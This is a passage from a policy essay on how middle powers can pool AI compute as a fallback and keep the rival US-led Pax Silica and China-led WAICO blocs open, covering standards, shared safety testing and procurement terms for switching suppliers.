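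Five percent can buy a good fallback but probably not a lasting place at the frontier. The seven-site plan also suits a fallback better than a frontier effort, since a fire or power cut at one site would leave the other six running. An open-weight model could supply the software at almost no cost, so the partners would mainly pay for processors, staff and practice.

### Rivalry, sites, chips and free models

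A joint frontier developer could worsen the rivalry between the AI powers, because extra competitors close to the lead can make everyone take more risks. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a responsible developer would attract scarce researchers and force its rivals to compete on safety. That is possible, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded with safety as a purpose, and the race continued. A better reply is that one joint developer could replace several national champions, leaving fewer teams competing at the frontier. The objection largely doesn't apply to the fallback and industrial models, because they don't threaten the leader's position.

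Partners also fight over sites and contracts. EuroHPC expects the seven gigafactories to be in at least seven member states, which suggests that the plan is meant to give many countries a share as well as to meet technical needs. The joint developer's core sites would be harder to agree on, since some members would get none. Airbus handled this by giving each country a different part of the work, but that locks in suppliers who may later fall behind. Brookings suggests that major spending should need approval from a large majority of members, so that no country can block it to get a factory, and that professionals should make the technical decisions.

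One partial answer is a bid by Nokia and four other companies to run sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden as a single gigafactory (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Each country would get a building, and customers would use them all as one service. Spreading the processors out makes very large training runs less efficient but does little harm to everyday use, so the arrangement is well suited to a fallback.

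Pooling can still leave a country dependent on US chips. Washington could refuse further deliveries of the 27,500 or so Nvidia processors that Noetra plans to use. Stan (2026) observes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that the gigafactories have the same weakness. However, an export order does not normally stop processors that are already running. If Noetra had all 27,500 running, 5% failed each year and Japan could replace none of them, about 23,600 would still work after three years. They would be slow compared with newer processors by then, but the factories that relied on them would have time to adjust.

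Partners can lengthen that time by building a joint reserve of processors and using smaller models that need fewer of them. Brookings also suggests developing chips that only run finished models, which are easier to make than training chips, and supporting manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung. These measures would not end American influence. Washington might respond to an independent grouping with new licence conditions, even if Pax Silica permits its members to form one, so partners need to build the reserve before a dispute starts.

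The strongest economic objection is that a government will find it hard to justify spending $1 billion on a general-purpose model when Chinese developers give away one that is only a few months behind the best. Abecassis and colleagues answer that licences can restrict military and commercial use, and that governments will probably stop the release of open models once the models become dangerous enough. China has not done so yet, and its developers still publish very capable models. But Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to the country's best models. If they did, a country that had never trained a model would need years to respond.

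Brookings' reply is more persuasive because it accepts most of the objection. Partners should adapt an open model whenever that is cheap and secure, and save their money for data, safety testing and installation in places where control matters. They might also pay one team to train a medium-sized model from scratch every year or two. This model would rarely be the best available, but the team would keep its ability to train models, and users would have a base model that came from neither AI power.

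### Testing the backup

Announcements say little about whether a country could cope without its main supplier. García-Herrero and Dutta propose measuring the share of critical work that has no alternative within the coalition, and the share that runs without an independent evaluation or any fallback. Governments could easily fill in both figures from paperwork, so it would be better to get them from a drill:

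1. Each partner lists its essential services and the models and cloud companies behind them.
2. On a day that the operators don't know in advance, the organisers cut the main supplier off from a sample of services, with staff ready to reconnect it.
3. The operators move the work to the shared backup and record how long it takes and how many errors follow.
4. The partners publish the share of services that moved successfully and repeat the drill every year.

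Suppose a country lists 200 essential services and claims that 120 have a backup. It tests 40 of those 120, and only ten switch to their backup within a day. If the sample is typical, about 30 services have a working backup, which is 15% of the total rather than the claimed 60%. The organisers should also test the backup under the load of all 200 services at once, because a system that can support ten hospitals may fail when a thousand need it.

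Purchasing is easier to track because partners can publish how much of their AI budgets they spend through joint contracts and how much goes to suppliers in other member countries. Both figures should rise if the partnership is working. But a joint contract with a single foreign supplier would also raise the first figure, while making every member dependent on the same company. The partners should therefore report the largest supplier's share alongside that figure.

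The partners can track whether they are duplicating less by counting the general-purpose models their governments fund. Cutting nine similar chatbots to two and spending the savings on models for hospitals, languages or factories would be clear progress. Dropping one of the last two would save a little more money, but the partners would no longer have an independent second model to use for catching the first one's mistakes.

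## Keeping rival AI blocs open and compatible

Even a country with a well-tested backup will keep buying most of its chips and models from the two AI powers. Each power now leads a group that other countries can join. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) followed in July 2026. Joining one does not yet rule out joining the other. If that changes, many countries may have to pick one side for everything from minerals to safety tests.

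### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, apparently 24 countries and the EU. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also counts Taiwan, but the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) lists Taiwan as a partner that has not signed. Washington seems to choose members for what they can supply. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money to invest.

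The Declaration, reprinted in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, places few duties on signatories, and none are legally binding. Signatories "encourage" joint projects, "intend" to cooperate on security and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole AI stack. The closest provision to an exclusivity clause is a promise to "seek to build and deploy only trusted information networks", including data centres, free from the control of countries or entities "of concern". The text does not name those countries or define control.

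In June, 35 countries also signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement. They agreed to regulate AI in a "pro-innovation" way and to explore exporting AI technology together, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to put growth ahead of strict regulation. The Declaration has no such passage, so the EU could sign it without changing its AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty".

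In return, members get a share in joint investments and a "concierge" service that helps them buy American AI products. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, ties it closely to the American AI Exports Program, which sells complete AI packages abroad. He has called the programme his country's "signature AI diplomacy initiative", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. But the Atlantic Council found that foreign companies apparently cannot join the consortia that offer these packages. In February the White House announced a National Champions Initiative to bring in partners' companies, but the Commerce Department's guidance the following month did not mention it. A chip designer from South Korea, a founding member of Pax Silica, could therefore be excluded from the packages.

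Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee supply either. When officials from at least two dozen countries met in Washington for the Pax Silica summit on 25 June, the American order that had led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models was still in force, and it applied equally to allies. Singapore signed the Declaration on the first day, yet it is one of the five countries for which the November chip rule requires a licence. In March the Carnegie Endowment wrote that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements attached. That remains true of the Declaration itself, but other rules cover the chips, and Washington can change them on its own.

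### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Eight more joined soon after, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. The members SESEC lists include Russia, Iran, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. A Chinese state body estimates that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's population, but China accounts for more than a third of those people. Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 members by mid-August.

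Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO has a treaty and a permanent headquarters. A Council makes its decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may join, and the Council can admit outsiders as observers. According to SESEC's summary, the agreement tasks the organisation with training people, running joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work, but gives its members hardly any duties. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonised technical standards, compatible systems and support for open-source software.

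Much of this has not yet been put into practice. After the signing, WAICO was still settling its leadership and internal rules. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first member to ratify it and would keep working to get the organisation running, Yicai reported.

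SESEC asks whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards by default. Most members have limited technical capacity, so the only proposal may often be Chinese. An early test will be whether the Council adopts a standard written by a Brazilian or Indonesian team.

### How Kazakhstan joined both

Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals that advanced chips need, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June, and Helberg welcomed it as the first member from Central Asia. Three weeks after the Washington summit, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended the announcement the next day and said WAICO could become a leading institution in world AI, Xinhua reported.

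No other country is known to have signed both. Reuters reported in August that the double membership had alarmed Washington and that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement. Stanciuc's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft, which does not name China, calls the Declaration a commitment rather than a "membership subscription" and tells countries to choose deliberately.

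No one has publicly confirmed that Washington sent the draft. It was undated, Reuters could not establish when it would go out, and the State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". Kazakhstan has not publicly left either group. All 35 governments may have received the message anyway, since they could read about it in the news. In late October, the Associated Press' *Countries caught between US, China-led AI blocs* (2026) still described many countries as in a tight spot.

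Kazakhstan's choice is easy to understand because it borders China and Russia, wants American investment in its mines, and has no reason to think that either AI power will always be a reliable supplier. Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that countries in this position are managing their dependencies, from minerals to legal norms, rather than choosing a side.

### The case for tight blocs

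An American official quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) doubted that a country could stay a trusted partner in one group while belonging to its rival. That doubt is plainly right for some kinds of cooperation. Pax Silica members that share lists of suspected chip smugglers will not want to give them to a government whose officials work in the same organisation as Russia's and Iran's. One member that enforces export controls carelessly can also undo the work of 24 careful ones.

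Another reason for a tight bloc is to secure customers for rare-earth refineries outside China. These refineries cost more to build, and nobody will build one if customers go back to Chinese suppliers whenever Chinese prices fall. Small groups of like-minded governments also decide faster, which matters when a mine or a chip factory takes years to build.

But exclusive membership is a clumsy way to get any of this. Governments can keep the smugglers' list within a smaller circle without Kazakhstan, which can still take part in everything else. A binding order would help the refinery more than loyalty would. If carmakers in the group promise to buy 30% of their magnets from the new plant for ten years, its owner can borrow against that promise. The carmakers can still buy the other 70% from China, and no country has to leave WAICO.

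### The case for overlapping membership

A country in both groups can compare offers and keep working with one AI power when the other cuts off access to a model or mineral. Overlapping membership also makes the groups less likely to cause a crisis. If each group demanded exclusivity, every new member would be a loss for the other side, and a mining agreement in Central Asia could turn into a contest between Washington and Beijing. China responded to the leaked letter by saying that making countries choose sides would hold back global progress and serve nobody.

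China has an obvious interest in saying so, because overlapping membership gives it access to America's partners, while the United States is unlikely to join WAICO. Beijing also gives up little by keeping membership open as long as it writes most of the proposals. But there is some truth in the line about being part of everything, because a foreign ministry with three AI specialists can't contribute much to two sets of working groups and may end up signing whatever either side proposes.

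Overlap seems the better default, as long as small inner circles handle the sensitive work. It gives up little that a tight bloc needs. A tight bloc would take away the bargaining power that lets Kazakhstan ask for a refinery at home rather than just sell ore. The Atlantic Council wants Pax Silica to pay for this kind of local processing because its current members cannot supply enough minerals.

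### What can keep the groups open

Several measures would help, and each has its opponents:

| Measure | Who must act | Main cost | Who resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusivity clauses | Washington and Beijing | Less leverage over members | Officials who want members to commit |
| Shared technical standards | Companies and national standards bodies | Years of engineers' time | Companies that keep customers through incompatible formats |
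| Accepting each other's safety tests | Regulators and testing institutes | Joint trials and visits to laboratories | Regulators who fear the blame for someone else's mistake |
| Portability in public contracts | Ministries that buy AI | A higher contract price | Sellers of complete packages |
| UN bodies open to all | All UN members | Slow agreement | The United States, which rejects global governance of AI |

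**Exclusivity.** Both groups could adopt one sentence confirming that members may join other organisations. For Pax Silica, the definition of control matters more. A strict reading of "only trusted" networks might exclude any data centre with Huawei chips or a Chinese model. A narrower reading would exclude only systems that a foreign government or company can enter, alter or shut down from outside. It would probably allow a Chinese open-weight model on a Kazakh server, but not a Chinese-run cloud service. Members should agree on the definition before they have to apply it in a dispute.

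**Standards.** Mobile phones show how shared standards keep rival countries' technology compatible. In the third generation, China promoted its own standard, TD-SCDMA, alongside European and American ones, and many phones worked on only some networks. For 5G, Chinese, European and American companies wrote one standard together, even as the US government was pushing Huawei's equipment out of American networks. That conflict still disrupted the work, because American engineers became unsure whether they could legally discuss technology with Huawei in meetings. In 2020 the Commerce Department had to issue a rule allowing it.

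AI needs common formats for model files, for messages between models and other software, and for incident reports. WAICO plans to harmonise standards, and the Atlantic Council wants Pax Silica to become a de facto regulatory zone. If WAICO and Pax Silica work separately, they will produce two sets of standards. Both could instead send their proposals to the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, where American and Chinese experts already serve together.

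Chemical regulation offers a useful precedent for recognizing AI safety tests across blocs. Under an OECD system that began in 1981, participating countries must accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed methods and passed inspection. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. Japan, the United States and India take part, as do Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa, so the system already includes members of both AI groups, though not China.

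The savings could be large for a small AI developer. Suppose a full test costs $2 million in each of five markets, or $10 million in total. If all five accept the results of one full test and each adds a local check for $200,000, the developer pays $3 million. However, developers might choose the most lenient laboratory. Governments could guard against this by sending every laboratory the same model with a hidden dangerous skill and suspending any laboratory that fails to find the skill.

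In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, Xinhua reported. The panel assesses risks and opportunities and presents its findings at the Dialogue each year. Every country can attend the Dialogue, including those that neither group has invited. Neither body can compel anyone to act, which limits what they can achieve but should make them easier for Washington to tolerate. A shared description of a danger is still useful because it lets regulators in Brasília and Tokyo design tests for the same danger.

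### What 1,041 policy documents agree on

Some researchers think the world's AI rules are already more compatible than talk of blocs suggests. The AIxGEO project at Cambridge's Bennett School analysed 1,041 policy documents from the past decade. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) attributes them to nine international bodies and names eight: the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The team found that the bodies had arrived at much the same priorities, including accountable algorithms, data protection, help for workers, security cooperation, and uses of AI in health and climate policy. It had expected them to divide along geopolitical lines.

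Turbov uses the term "functional equivalence" for different rules that do the same job. On transparency, APEC stresses that officials should authorise and oversee AI decisions. ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 relies on shared principles. In Turbov's view, all four let the people affected examine, contest and correct a decision. Governments should therefore ask whether a partner's rules protect people equally well rather than whether they look the same.

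That is sensible advice, but the evidence for convergence is weaker than the number of documents suggests. Turbov does not explain how the team coded the texts or what would have counted as divergence. The bodies are also not independent, since they share many members and borrow from one another. Turbov attributes the convergence to separate institutions facing similar problems, yet also reports that the OECD's 2019 principles had become the G20's baseline by 2024. At least that part of the agreement looks like copying. Copying would still help compatibility, but the agreement may last only as long as the OECD keeps its prestige.

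Rules that agree on paper can also differ in practice, because "transparency" can mean different things. Suppose an AI system rejects a woman's loan application. A rule that requires only disclosure would tell her that AI was involved but might leave her nobody to appeal to, while a rule that requires only official oversight would ensure that a person had approved the system, though she might never hear of it. A bank that satisfies one rule could easily break the other.

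The founding texts of the two groups show the same problem of similar wording hiding a disagreement. Pax Silica's signatories want "trustworthy systems", and WAICO's want AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy. But under the Pax Silica Declaration, trust depends partly on who controls a system, so a buyer who applied that standard strictly could reject a Chinese product that had passed every safety test. The transatlantic dispute over personal data also arose between governments that both claimed to protect it.

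Governments would learn more from a practical trial than from more documents. Regulators in, say, Singapore, Kenya and Germany could each try to approve the same hospital AI system using only the other two's test results. If they ended up repeating 80% of the tests, their rules would not yet be equivalent for developers' purposes, but the regulators would know which tests to work on.

Turbov's examples suggest beginning with climate adaptation, pandemic preparedness and education, which all the bodies in the study list among their priorities. ASEAN shows that overlap can work between whole groups as well as for single countries, since it discusses compatible standards with the United States and takes part in China's governance initiative without adopting it.

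### A ministry buys a complete package

A public buyer can make compatibility a legal duty without waiting for a treaty. Suppose a health ministry buys an American full-stack package for $100 million over five years, to run appointments, prescriptions and payments. Before signing, it asks for these terms (all figures are invented):

| Term | What the contract requires | Price over five years |
|---|---|---|
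| Data export | Every night, a full copy of records, settings and logs goes to the ministry's own servers in a documented format | $3 million |
| Model replacement | The ministry may run any lawful model on the hardware, and its applications must work with a second one | $5 million |
| Tested exit | Once a year, staff move a sample of services to the second model and another host within a week | $2 million |

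The terms must work without the supplier's help. A clause requiring the supplier to hand over the data after a cut-off offers little protection, because a government order may forbid this. The data is therefore copied out every night, and the second model should have open weights and run on machines that someone in the country controls.

Suppose the supplier withdraws for good, and each day without the system costs $1 million in overtime, late payments and cancelled operations. Without the terms, the ministry needs 90 days to install a replacement and spends $20 million on recovering its data, so the cut-off costs $110 million. With the terms, it needs seven days and spends $3 million, so the cut-off costs $10 million. The terms therefore save $100 million in a cut-off. Since they cost $10 million, they pay for themselves if the chance of a permanent cut-off during the contract is at least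 10%, or about 2% a year.

The terms are less useful against short interruptions. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days in June. An interruption of that length would cost the ministry $19 million without the terms, or $10 million with them if it moved its services at once. Even if such an interruption were certain, the terms would save only $9 million, slightly less than they cost. A ministry worried only about short interruptions should buy the data copy and keep paper forms ready.

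The terms also help when there is no crisis, because a supplier that has watched its customer move a service within a week has to take the next negotiation seriously. If that lowers the price of the next $100 million contract by 5%, the net cost of the terms is $5 million, and a 5% chance of a permanent cut-off is enough to justify them.

Suppliers will most resist the right to run any lawful model, because it lets buyers replace one part of the bundle. Washington may resist it too if the replacement is Chinese. The same terms belong in contracts for Chinese packages, where the model may be free to copy but the applications may depend on software for Huawei's chips. Small countries have little chance of getting such terms alone. If twenty ministries published identical terms, a supplier could not easily refuse them all, and WAICO or Pax Silica could circulate the text to members at almost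 no cost.

These terms can fail unnoticed if the nightly copy stops or the yearly exercise keeps using the easiest service. The ministry's auditors should therefore choose the service for each exercise and restore a sample of the copied data from scratch.

### When common standards reduce variety

Standards make it easier to replace one system with another, but they can make the systems more alike. Suppose two countries each test new models, and each test misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If the tests' errors are independent, only 1% of dangerous models pass both. If the countries replace them with one common test of the same quality, developers save money, but 10% of dangerous models pass.

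The local checks that each market adds to a shared test can repair much of this. Even a simple check that catches only half of what the shared test missed would bring the figure down to 5%. A second country's check could halve it again if it tested for different things. But this works only if the checks differ, so countries should avoid harmonising them too.

Whoever writes a standard tends to fit it to their own products. If American and Chinese companies write most of the drafts, a rule on "adequate documentation" may suit a company with 200 compliance staff but overwhelm one with 20. A middle power can limit this by paying engineers from universities and small companies to attend standards meetings, which costs far less than a data centre.

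It also helps to standardise how systems connect, but not how they work internally. An electrical socket works with a lamp or a drill because its standard doesn't specify what the power is for. AI connections are harder to keep neutral. If a common message format assumes every model reads and writes text, it won't suit a Japanese model that controls robot arms through streams of sensor data, and the model's developers may have to add a chatbot just to sell to a public buyer. Before adopting a format, a standards committee could require that it has worked with at least one very unusual system.
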